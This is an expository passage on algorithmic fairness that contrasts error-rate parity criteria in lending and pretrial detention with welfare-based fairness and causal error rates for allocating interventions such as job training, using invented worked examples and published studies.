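# Error-Rate Parity and Welfare-Based Fairness in Decisions That Allocate Interventions

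## What error-rate parity and welfare-based fairness each ask

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether rules that use data to make decisions about people treat them fairly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, most of the literature deals with rules that allocate benefits and burdens, and much of it compares how a rule treats different groups, such as races or sexes.

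A bank deciding on loans uses income and credit history to estimate each applicant's chance of repaying, and lends where the chance is good enough to make money. An employment office with more jobless clients than training places can also make predictions, such as who will still be out of work in a year. But that prediction is not enough to decide whom to train, because the course is meant to change the outcome. A client who will have a job next month anyway gains little from a place, and so does a client whom the course cannot help. The office needs to know how much a place would help each person and, since it cannot train everyone, decide whose gain matters most.

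Researchers have mostly judged rules like the bank's by error-rate parity, which requires a decision rule to make a given kind of error equally often in each group. Rules like the office's suit a different test, welfare-based fairness, which considers how much well-being an allocation produces, who receives that well-being, and what the allocation costs.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score is a number that summarizes what the decision-maker knows about a person. The bank's score is the estimated probability that an applicant with given features will repay. The bank picks a threshold and lends to everyone who scores above it.

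The threshold comes from the bank's own gains and losses. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default costs it $1,500. Lending to someone who repays with probability p brings in 1,000p − 1,500(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive when p is above 0.6. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the general result: once each kind of correct and mistaken decision is assigned a loss, the rule with the lowest expected loss is a threshold on the score. If the two kinds of mistake have equal losses, the threshold is one half. The bank's average gain is the decision-maker's utility, which some authors call vendor utility. It leaves out what the applicant stands to gain or lose from the loan.

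Crossing the decision with the outcome gives four possibilities.

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank lends** | true positive | false positive |
| **Bank refuses** | false negative | true negative |

The true positive rate is the share of people who get a loan among those who would repay it, and the false positive rate is the share who get one among those who would default. Each rate's denominator is the total of one column of the table, so the false positive rate differs from the share of loans that go bad, though people often confuse them.

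In this example, which uses invented figures, 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the bank uses a threshold of 0.6 for everyone. The last column shows what would happen if the bank lowered the threshold for group B alone.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 48 | 18 | 24 |
| Would default | 40 | 70 | 70 |
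| Would default and get a loan | 8 | 7 | 21 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of all applicants who get a loan | 56% | 25% | 45% |

Under the common threshold, a good payer in group B has a 60% chance of a loan and a good payer in group A has an 80% chance. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used this gap as the test of discrimination. Their criterion of equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates across groups. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates. If D is the decision, Y the outcome and G the group, equalized odds requires P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B) for both y = 1 (repays) and y = 0 (defaults). Equal opportunity requires this only for y = 1.

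The lower threshold for group B satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds. Of the twenty additional borrowers, six repay and fourteen default, and the bank loses $15,000 on net. The defaults also hurt the borrowers, but the true positive rate does not count defaults.

Statistical parity, an older idea, requires equal shares of positive decisions in each group, whatever the outcomes. Neither threshold for group B meets it. Hardt and colleagues objected that it would rule out even a perfect prediction. A bank that lent to exactly the 60 and the 30 who would repay would satisfy equalized odds but fail statistical parity. Their own criteria become easier to meet as prediction improves. Another family of criteria requires that a given score correspond to the same likelihood of the outcome in every group. When groups repay at different rates, no imperfect score can meet both this requirement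 and equalized odds.

To check statistical parity, an auditor needs only the decisions and the group memberships. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also require recorded outcomes to compare the decisions against, but nothing more. These criteria are therefore easy to apply, which helps explain their spread.

### What an intervention changes

The textbook chapter points out that this setup assumes the decision-maker's actions cannot influence the outcome. In its counterexample, a model flags a student as likely to drop out. If the school responds with extra teaching, the student may stay, and the prediction then looks wrong because the school acted on it.

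Models for lending and pretrial detention usually avoid the difficulty by treating one of the two outcomes as known. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that prediction-based systems usually model the outcome under a single decision, such as crime if released, and take the outcome under the alternative for granted. For example, an applicant who is denied a loan cannot default on it. In job training, neither outcome can be taken for granted, because a client may or may not find work, with or without the course.

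Statisticians give each person two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the intervention and Y(0) without it. Here each outcome equals 1 if the person finds a job within the year and 0 if not, which makes four types of client. In *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) call a person a responder if they have the good outcome if and only if given the intervention. An anti-responder is the reverse, such as a client who turns down a job offer to finish the course and then finds nothing. The intervention makes no difference to the other two types, who either find a job with or without it or don't find one in either case.

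Baseline risk is the probability that a person with given features has the bad outcome without the intervention, P(Y(0) = 0 | X = x). Expected benefit is the average change in outcome that the intervention causes for people with those features, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], also called the conditional average treatment effect. It equals the share of responders minus the share of anti-responders.

Consider three kinds of client, 100 of each, again with invented figures.

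| | Welders whose certificates have lapsed | People caring for a sick relative | Recent graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a job either way | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Find a job only with training (responders) | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Find no job either way | 40 | 65 | 20 |
| Find a job only without training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline risk | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Expected benefit, in percentage points | 30 | 5 | 20 |

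The welders and the carers have the same baseline risk, so a model that predicts unemployment would give them identical scores. But the course helps the welders six times as much as the carers, because it can fix a lapsed certificate but not a lack of free hours. The graduates have a much lower risk than the carers but gain four times as much from the course. The office can know all this only on average. It never sees both potential outcomes for the same person, so it cannot identify which individuals respond to the course.

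Evidence suggests that such gaps also occur in real programs. The Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system in the United States estimates how likely each new claimant of unemployment insurance is to use up the benefit, and requires those at highest risk to attend employment and training services. A US Department of Labor paper on profiling defends this on grounds of efficiency as well as need, on the theory that services should be most effective for workers who would otherwise be unemployed the longest. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective Than the Services Themselves?*, tested this using the program's random assignment of some claimants. The program shortened the average claim by about 2.2 weeks, but the claimants with the longest expected claims did not appear to benefit disproportionately. Exits from benefit also coincided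 with claimants learning that attendance was mandatory, rather than with any training, so shorter claims do not necessarily mean that claimants were better off.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) supports the same conclusion. It reports a field experiment with more than 53,000 college students on prompts to renew financial aid applications early. Prompting the students least likely to renew was detrimental, and those in the middle of the range were the best to target. Ranking by risk will still find the people who gain where a remedy works for nearly everyone who needs it, but whether it does so in a particular program has to be measured.

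### Adding up well-being

To compare one allocation with another, an office needs some way to put gains to different people on one scale. Economists do this with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's well-being into one ranking of possible outcomes. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, use the basic form. Person i has well-being u_i and a welfare weight w_i, which fixes how much one more unit of benefit to that person counts. The planner chooses who receives the good so as to make

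W = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + … + w_nu_n

as large as possible, while handing out no more than a budget of B units. Equal weights give the utilitarian total, and placing all the weight on the worst-off person gives the rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, with many positions in between.

Suppose the employment office has 200 training places for its 300 clients. Training the welders and the graduates produces 50 additional jobs, while training the two groups with the highest baseline risk, the welders and the carers, produces 35. If a job is worth the same to anyone, the first choice is better. The second can still be right if the office holds that the carers have a stronger claim. Under the formula, a job for a carer must then count more than four times as much as a job for a graduate, because training produces 20 additional jobs per hundred graduates and 5 per hundred carers.

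Suppose instead that the office must satisfy equal opportunity across the three groups, with "would benefit" in place of "would repay". Because it cannot tell clients apart within a group, it can reach the same share of responders in each only by training the same share of each group, two thirds. That yields about 37 additional jobs. It also gives a chance of a place to the five carers who would find work with the course, whom the 50-job allocation leaves out. Those five would have good reason to complain about being left out, and if most of the carers are women, an auditor would notice the resulting gap between the sexes.

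In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) compare a designer who maximizes accuracy subject to a parity constraint with one who maximizes a sum of group utilities, possibly with extra concern for the worse-off group. They prove that for any such pair of designers, there is some population on which the two choose differently. In their example, most members of one group need a medical treatment, most members of the other do not, and the designer can observe only group membership. The welfare designer treats everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. If 80% of each group fits its group's pattern, this decision is right for 80% of patients, whereas any rule that satisfies equalized odds must treat both groups at the same rate and is right for only 50%. The two designers can also agree. If most people in both groups needed the treatment, both designers would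 treat everyone.

The welfare approach has its own weakness, because its results depend on how the utility function u is defined. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, define an allocation problem as the choice of a rule that maximizes expected utility while serving no more than a fixed share of the population, and they apply it to job seekers in Germany. One of their utility functions counts every place given to a person at high risk of long-term unemployment, whether or not the place helps that person, so a planner could maximize it without helping anyone. They also argue that the size of the program is a choice, and that adding places may do far more good than perfecting the ranking.

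### Where the contrast comes from

Kallus and Zhou explicitly distinguish the two traditions in an appendix. They argue that social welfare, meaning a balance between efficiency and program costs, is an important factor in the original design of interventions. They contrast this with the literature on fair classification, which studied lending and criminal risk prediction and where, they write, the "overriding concerns are primarily those of vendor utility". Hu and Chen made a similar criticism the same year, arguing that most methods optimize the vendor's welfare and so cannot be used to tell how individuals and groups fare.

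This contrast is a little too sharp. A court is not a vendor in the way a bank is, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the goal in criminal justice as detaining fewer people while protecting the public, which is a welfare goal of a sort. Kallus and Zhou still use error rates when they turn to interventions. Most of their paper is about estimating true positive rates among responders, because a lower rate in one group suggests that the program is failing people there who could have benefited. They leave open whether a program should correct the difference.

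A decision's sector does not settle which criterion fits it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that American courts use the same pretrial risk predictions to recommend detention and to recommend supervised release, which in some places brings counseling and social services. A loan can also be an intervention, and Mitchell and colleagues remark that refusing one to a person who wants to study does a different kind of harm from refusing one for a vacation home. The criterion therefore has to be chosen for each decision, based on whose gains and losses set the threshold, whether the decision changes the outcome, and how much is known about the decision's benefits.

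## Error-rate parity in lending and pretrial detention

A bank deciding whether to grant a loan and a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial both rely on an estimate of how likely a bad outcome is. The cutoff in each case depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Researchers developed error-rate parity largely around these two decisions, and disputes about it mostly concern how a cutoff affects groups whose risks differ.

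### The lender's threshold

The bank in the opening section broke even at a repayment probability p of 0.6. For any gain and loss, the average return on a loan is p × gain − (1 − p) × loss, which is positive when

p > loss / (gain + loss).

With a gain of 20 and a loss of 80, the cutoff is 80/100, or 0.8. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so a bank that loses four dollars on a default for every dollar it earns on a repaid loan has a cutoff of 0.8 whatever the size of the loan. At ten to one, the cutoff is about 0.91. Cutoffs in lending tend to be high because a default costs the bank the amount it lent, while repayment earns it only the interest, as Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) point out in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*.

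The formula does not include the applicant's group, so a bank that seeks only profit and knows each applicant's repayment probability will use the same cutoff for every group.

### Credit scores and the cost of poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, sorted by the holder's race. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for a prime loan, and 82% of people at that score did not default. The study took 82% as the lender's break-even point, which is nearly the 0.8 derived above. (The chance of default on a single new loan is much lower, at about 2%.)

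With one cutoff for everyone, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default. Equal opportunity removes this gap by setting a separate cutoff for each group. In the study's calculations, a single race-blind cutoff kept 99.3% of the profit a lender would make by choosing the most profitable cutoff for each group. Equal opportunity kept 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%.

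Hardt and colleagues also argued that their criteria rightly shift the burden of poor prediction from the people being judged to the decision maker. Suppose that two groups have 100 applicants each, and that 60 in each would repay. For one group, the bank's data perfectly identify who would repay, so it lends to all 60. For the other group the data are useless, so every applicant gets an estimated repayment probability of 0.6, below the bank's cutoff of 0.8, and nobody gets a loan. The 60 applicants in that group who would have repaid bear most of the harm, and if the group is small, the bank has little reason to collect better data on it. Under equal opportunity, the bank must either lend to the second group at a loss or turn away applicants in the first group who would repay. Either choice loses the bank money, but it can avoid the loss by learning to predict better, whereas the applicants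 cannot improve the predictions.

Equalized odds creates a stronger incentive, because the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as the group it predicts worst. Equalized odds also made loans slightly harder to get for good payers of every race, which weakens the case for it. The incentive argument in general assumes that better data exist and that lending at a loss does not harm the extra borrowers.

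Hardt and colleagues also proved that the criteria cannot distinguish between some situations that most people would judge differently. They constructed two such situations. In one, the most accurate score uses group membership directly, as a substitute for information about the person. In the other, the score is the applicant's wealth, which determines repayment and happens to differ between the groups. The statistics linking score, group and outcome are identical in both, so no test that uses only those three can tell them apart. They therefore treated a gap in error rates as a reason to investigate and not as proof of discrimination.

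### COMPAS and the impossibility results

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk from 1 to 10, using more than 100 factors that include age and criminal history but not race. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled risky. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than black defendants to have been labeled low-risk.

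In pretrial detention, a positive decision burdens the person who receives it. A false positive is a person who would have stayed out of trouble but is labeled high-risk and may be jailed.

Defenders of COMPAS, including its developer Northpointe, responded with a different test, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group. The tool roughly met this standard. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that 60% of white and 61% of black defendants who scored seven reoffended.

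Both sides had their facts right, but *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that a score can almost never pass both tests. The paper considers three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in each group for people who go on to reoffend, and the same average score in each group for people who do not. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same overall rate, called the base rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

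Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a parallel result for yes-or-no labels. The result uses the predictive value, the share of people labeled high-risk who reoffend. An invented example shows why it holds. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B would reoffend, and that a tool has the same error rates for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
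|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, labeled high risk (70%) | 35 | 21 |
| Would not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| Of these, labeled high risk (20%) | 10 | 14 |
| Predictive value | 35 of 45, or 78% | 21 of 35, or 60% |

The error rates match, but a high-risk label is right 78% of the time in group A and 60% of the time in group B. This does not depend on the particular numbers. If b is a group's base rate, the ratio of correct to mistaken labels is

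b / (1 − b) × true positive rate / false positive rate.

If both groups have the same error rates, the second fraction is the same for both, so the ratios can match only when the base rates do. The exception is a tool that never mistakenly labels anyone high risk, since its predictive value is 100% in every group.

If the designer instead requires equal predictive value, the tool must reach 78% in group B. To do that while still catching 21 of the 30 reoffenders, it can mislabel only 6 of the other 70 people, a false positive rate of about 9%, compared with 20% in group A. ProPublica found this pattern, which can arise without any intent to treat the groups differently.

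The tool in the table also fails statistical parity, because it labels 45% of group A and 35% of group B high risk. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) shows that a rule can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only if base rates are equal or the rule is no better than chance. In the paper's invented mortgage example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. The starting rule selects 30% of the good payers and 30% of the bad payers in each group, so it satisfies both criteria but identifies good payers no better than a lottery would.

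### Work on the trade-off since

Later work has mostly confirmed and extended these results. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) generalizes them from particular combinations of criteria to any finite list of criteria. It also shows that when base rates differ between groups, removing all information about group membership from the data, both overall and within each outcome, removes all of the data's predictive power.

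*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) adds departures from calibration and from balanced errors into a single total. In its experiments with COMPAS data, standard methods for reducing one kind of unfairness tended to increase another and to raise the total. Adding features to the model made it more accurate and lowered the total. This supports the view of Hardt and colleagues that better prediction is the least painful remedy, though it does not help a court that has already used all its data.

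Even the defense of COMPAS holds only for the scores themselves. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) reanalyzed the Broward data, counting a score of 5 or more as high risk. The predictive value was lower for white defendants than for all races pooled. This can happen even when scores are calibrated. If fewer members of a group have very high scores, those above the cutoff will be closer to it on average, and a smaller share of them will reoffend.

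The earlier proofs treat base rates as fixed. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) instead let people decide whether to comply with a rule, such as a tax law, knowing how an algorithm will judge them. Someone complies if the cost of doing so is less than the value of a favorable decision times how much complying raises the chance of getting one, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. An institution can therefore equalize the error rates, then adjust the value of a favorable decision in each group until both groups comply equally often. The base rates then match, and so do the predictive values.

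This requires another kind of unequal treatment. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, compliance costs follow bell curves of the same shape in both groups, but the average is one unit higher in group Y than in group X. With a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, a favorable decision would have to be worth two units more to members of group Y, so the same decision would have different consequences for each group. Equal consequences are possible only for some patterns of costs. Penn and Patty also say that their model does not fit behavior that has already happened, such as offenses on a criminal record, so it would be of limited use for a score that relies on past offenses.

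### One cutoff, unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that unequal error rates may be the wrong thing to worry about. In their analysis, p is the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and c is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. If c is 0.25, preventing one violent crime is worth detaining four people. The net benefit of detaining someone is p − c, so a court that wants to maximize total net benefit should detain everyone whose risk is at least c. Like the lender's rule, this applies one cutoff to everyone.

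They then prove that if the court must also meet a parity requirement, the best rule still uses cutoffs, but each group has its own. For instance, the court might detain white defendants whose risk is above 10% and black defendants only if theirs is above 20%. They consider statistical parity, equal false positive rates, and statistical parity among defendants with similar criminal records.

A common cutoff fails these tests because of what economists call infra-marginality. An error rate depends on everyone beyond the cutoff, including people far beyond it, so it reflects the spread of risk in a group as well as the court's standard. In this invented example, the cutoff is 40% and both groups have the same base rate.

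| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, each with a 50% risk | 50 | 20 |
| Released | 50, each with a 10% risk | 80, each with a 25% risk |
| Would reoffend, in total | 30 | 30 |
| Would not reoffend, in total | 70 | 70 |
| Would not reoffend but detained | 25 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 36% | 14% |

The court has treated equally risky people alike, but the false positive rate in group C is two and a half times that in group D. To close the gap, the court could detain 20 people from group D whose risk is 25%, or release 30 people from group C whose risk is 50%. Either way, it would hold members of the two groups to different standards. In the United States, judges would probably apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test for equal protection, to race-specific cutoffs.

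A common cutoff does not prove that decisions are fair, however, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain how an official could use one to discriminate. Suppose that 20% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and that the cutoff for detention is 30%. An official who wants to free all white defendants can sort black defendants into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignore individual information about white defendants and score them all at 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone, yet only black defendants go to jail. They compare this to redlining, in which American lenders refused loans to whole neighborhoods and so ignored the good credit of individual minority applicants. Poor prediction hurts a group when its average falls on the wrong side of the cutoff, as with the good payers above, and protects it when the average falls on the right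 side. An auditor therefore needs to know which information went into the score.

The argument for a common cutoff also depends on measuring the right outcome, because if the risk estimates are biased, the same cutoff holds people to different standards. Courts observe arrests, not crimes, so if police patrol minority neighborhoods more heavily, the data will exaggerate the difference in risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues think violent crime is less prone to this problem than minor offenses, because the racial makeup of people arrested for it agrees with reports from victims. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) puts more weight on the gap between rearrest and reoffending, and on the designers' choice of which one a tool predicts.

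### What parity cost in Broward County

To measure how large the conflict is in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 3,377 black and white defendants. They built a model that left out race and predicted violent reoffending within two years slightly better than COMPAS did. They then looked for the cutoffs that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, about the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

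With a single cutoff, the rule detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of those who were black and 14% of those who were white. The next table gives the estimated losses from removing such gaps, compared with the single cutoff.

| Requirement | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
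|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (statistical parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the single cutoff would have released the person. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining each such person means releasing a riskier one.

These losses are substantial, but they depend on the setup. The estimates use arrests over two years as a proxy for arrests before trial. They also assume that the court keeps detaining the same number of people, without addressing whether it should. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest ways to reduce wrongful detention while keeping a single cutoff, such as collecting more data, raising the cutoff for everyone, or replacing jail with supervision in the community so that mistakes do less harm.

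### Whose utility sets the cutoff

Kallus and Zhou, as described earlier, say that vendor utility was the overriding concern in the lending and criminal justice literature. This misdescribes the court's objective. Corbett-Davies and colleagues have the court maximize public safety net of the social and economic costs of detention, and no vendor profits from the cutoff. The criticism still has some force, because the defendant's interests enter only through c, which is the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that jailing a mother who is the sole caretaker of her children does more harm than jailing someone without children, and that their measure ignores long-term effects.

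The method also allows a finer measure. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) uses the same Broward data but lets the costs vary with the defendant's characteristics, drawing on a cost-benefit analysis of pretrial detention in the United States. It counts the costs of detention to the defendant, the family, the employer and the government. The resulting welfare calculation still takes the form of a prediction and a cutoff.

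The claim fits lending better. In *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, Hu and Chen (2018) ask what a planner would have to believe for a lender's decisions to be society's best use of loans. If a loan benefits richer people less, a planner could justify treating two applicants with equal scores alike only by giving more weight to the richer one's well-being. A bank that treats them alike produces the same effect without having to state such a belief.

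Liu and colleagues calculate a separate break-even point for borrowers. In their simulations, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, so a loan improves the score on average when the chance of repayment is above 150/225, or two thirds. A bank that loses four dollars on a default for every dollar it gains on a repaid loan has a cutoff of 0.8. It will therefore refuse applicants with a chance below two thirds, whom a loan would hurt on average, but also those between two thirds and 0.8, whom a loan would help.

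Liu and colleagues use an "outcome curve" to show how a group's average credit score changes as a bank lends to more of its members. If the bank lends to the applicants most likely to repay first, the average rises until the next applicant has a two-thirds chance of repaying, then declines. With enough further lending, the average falls below where it would have been with no loans, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. A profit-seeking bank never lends that much, as long as it requires a higher chance of repayment than the two-thirds at which a borrower's expected score change is zero. A parity requirement that makes the bank lend more can move the group closer to the peak or past it.

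The loan example from the opening section shows how this can happen. Under the common threshold, 18 members of group B repaid and 7 defaulted, so the group gained 18 × 75 − 7 × 150 = 300 points. Lowering the threshold to satisfy equal opportunity led to 24 repaid loans and 21 defaults, so the group lost 1,350 points.

Liu and colleagues then ran the model on the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, restricted to black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, statistical parity caused active harm to the black group, while equal opportunity left that group's average change in score about the same as under profit maximization. At a ratio of ten to one, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the criteria caused active harm. In theory, equal opportunity can also make the bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than profit maximization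 would, if profit maximization already approves a larger share of that group's borrowers who would repay. Liu and colleagues conclude that no general rule identifies the better criterion, because the answer depends on how scores are distributed in each group.

Parity does better if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness. The bank then lends the group too little to start with, so a requirement to lend more is more likely to help. This qualification matters because biased measurement is one of the main reasons people ask for parity.

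Liu and colleagues also propose an alternative that directly maximizes the disadvantaged group's average improvement, subject to a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. The solution is again a cutoff, but the bank stops lending when the next loan would do the borrower more harm than good or when it reaches the limit on lost profit. This requires a reliable model of how a loan affects the borrower. Their simple model looks one step ahead, measures well-being by credit score, and assumes that a refusal changes nothing. They note that the last assumption is easy to drop by subtracting the average effect of refusal from the average effect of a loan. The bank would then use the loan's expected benefit, the same quantity that the employment office needed for its training places.

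## What counts as an error when the decision changes the outcome

A bank's records show which borrowers repaid but not which refused applicants would have. The bank could estimate its true positive rate by lending to a few of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. An employment office never sees the same client both with and without the course, so it never learns which clients respond to it. An auditor who wants to compare the office's error rates across groups has to estimate that missing label under some assumption or use a different label, and the choice can change which group appears to be treated worse.

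### Counting responders

Kallus and Zhou identify the four types of client from the opening section by two digits, the outcome without the intervention followed by the outcome with it. The share of responders is p01 and the share of anti-responders is p10. The shares who find a job either way and neither way are p11 and p00. Expected benefit is p01 − p10. The true positive rate for group a becomes

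P(D = 1 | Y(1) > Y(0), G = a),

which is the share of the group's responders who get a place. The false positive rate is the share of everyone else in the group who gets one.

For a program that hands out a benefit, Kallus and Zhou consider a gap in true positive rates arguably more serious than a gap in false positive rates. A false positive gap still matters, because one group then receives more of the places that don't advance the program's goal, and responders lose those places. Trainees may see those places differently, since a course can be worth having even if it doesn't lead to a job by the program's deadline.

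Gaps can appear even when the office knows the expected benefit for every set of features and applies one cutoff to everyone. If the office's records reveal little about a group and the group's average benefit is below the cutoff, its responders miss out, like the good payers whom the bank's data could not identify.

### What a randomized trial leaves open

Suppose the office assigns places at random, and 50% of clients with a place find a job, compared with 40% of clients without one. The course therefore raises employment by 10 percentage points on average. The following two populations, among others, would produce that result.

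| Per 100 clients | Course harms nobody | Course harms many |
|---|---|---|
| Find a job either way | 40 | 0 |
| Find a job only with training (responders) | 10 | 50 |
| Find a job only without training (anti-responders) | 0 | 40 |
| Find no job either way | 50 | 10 |
| Find a job if all 100 train | 50 | 50 |
| Find a job if none train | 40 | 40 |

Every value in between fits the data too, since each additional anti-responder can be offset by one additional responder. A bigger trial would only measure the 50% and the 40% more precisely. The first figure is p01 + p11 and the second is p10 + p11, so their difference is p01 − p10, and nothing in the data separates those two terms. Kallus and Zhou prove that true positive rates among responders, and the gaps in those rates between groups, are therefore not identifiable in general, which means that different values are consistent with the same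 data.

### A formula for programs that harm nobody

The problem goes away if the intervention never harms anyone, an assumption known as monotone treatment response. Then p10 is zero, the share of responders equals the expected benefit, and Bayes' rule gives

true positive rate = (average benefit among the treated in the group × share of the group treated) / average benefit in the group.

The numerator is the share of the group who are responders and have a place, and the denominator is the share who are responders. A trial can provide every term.

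In this invented example, the office has 200 younger and 200 older clients. Half of each group lost their jobs recently, and the office trains only those clients.

| | Younger clients | Older clients |
|---|---|---|
| Recently unemployed: find a job with / without training | 50% / 40% | 50% / 40% |
| Long-term unemployed: find a job with / without training | 35% / 30% | 40% / 30% |
| Average benefit among the treated | 10 points | 10 points |
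| Average benefit in the whole group | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| True positive rate if training harms nobody | 67% | 50% |

The office trains 0.10 × 0.5 / 0.075, or about 67%, of younger responders and 0.10 × 0.5 / 0.10, or 50%, of older responders. It trains the same share of clients in both groups, but it misses a larger share of the older responders because the course would have done more for the older clients it left out than for the younger ones.

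Kallus and Zhou consider the assumption reasonable for programs that add a resource and take nothing away. Job training is a doubtful case, since time in class leaves less time for the job search. A trial could refute the assumption by finding some kind of client who does worse with the course, but no trial could confirm it. The two populations in the earlier table have the same trial results, even though the first satisfies the assumption and the second violates it badly.

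### Bounds when some people may be harmed

Kallus and Zhou therefore ask how far the answer could move if the assumption is somewhat wrong. The auditor sets an upper limit, B, on the share of clients with any given features whom the course might harm. For every client harmed, there must be one more responder than the average benefit implies. The true positive rate is highest if the office trains all of these additional responders and lowest if it trains none of them.

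With B at 5%, the younger clients' rate could be as high as 15/(15 + 5), or 75%, and as low as 10/(10 + 10), or 50%. The next table gives these bounds for both groups.

| Course harms | True positive rate, younger | True positive rate, older | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| At most 2% of each kind of client | 59% to 71% | 45% to 55% | 4 to 25 |
| At most 5% of each kind | 50% to 75% | 40% to 60% | −10 to 35 |
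| As many as the data allow | 22% to 91% | 20% to 83% | −61 to 71 |

At 2%, the auditor can still conclude that the office reaches younger responders more often, but at 5% the auditor can't tell which group does worse. The data do limit how high this figure can be, because the number of people who miss out on a job because of the course can't exceed the number who would have found one without it, or the number who end up without one after training.

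Kallus and Zhou prove that every value inside the bounds fits the data, so the bounds can't be narrowed without knowledge from outside the trial, such as how often trainees turn down offers. They suggest that the evidence of a disparity is strong if even the smallest possible gap is above zero, and that a responsible official should worry if the largest possible gap is big.

### The French job-training trial

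They tested the method on data from a large French experiment that randomly assigned job seekers to a public counseling program, a private one, or neither. They compared the 3,385 people assigned to the public program with the control group, about 7,950 people in all. The public program raised the employment rate by 2.3 percentage points.

They used half the data to estimate each person's expected benefit, based on features such as education, past salary and the reason for unemployment. They used the other half to calculate what would happen if the agency served everyone whose expected benefit was above a cutoff, and repeated this for many cutoffs. They averaged the results over 50 random splits.

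The true positive rate, the share of responders (people the program would help) who got a place, was lower for people over 26 than for younger people, by up to about 0.1. It differed little or not at all by sex or nationality. False positive rates may have differed by age, sex and nationality, with men more likely than women to get a place that would not help them. The ranking also disadvantaged older people. A younger non-responder was clearly more likely to rank above an older responder than an older non-responder was to rank above a younger responder.

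The bounds on the true positive rates were wide because the average effect was small. If the program harmed nobody, about 23 of every 1,000 job seekers were responders. If it harmed 10 of every 1,000, 33 were responders, over 40% more, and the data don't show which of them the rule would have reached. Many real programs have effects this small, so auditors will often face the same difficulty. The analysis also ignored regional differences in the odds of assignment and people who did not take up their assigned program. It is better evidence that a benefit-based rule can miss older responders than of how many it would miss in France.

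### Comparing people whom the decision affects alike

Equal true positive rates among responders put no separate requirement on the other three types. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, proposed a stricter criterion that covers all four. Principal fairness requires that among people of the same type, the chance of a positive decision not depend on the group:

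P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1), G) = P(D = 1 | Y(0), Y(1)).

In the main example, a judge detains or releases people before trial, and the outcome is whether they commit a new crime. The four types are called dangerous, preventable, backlash and safe. The illustration has 500 people in each group.

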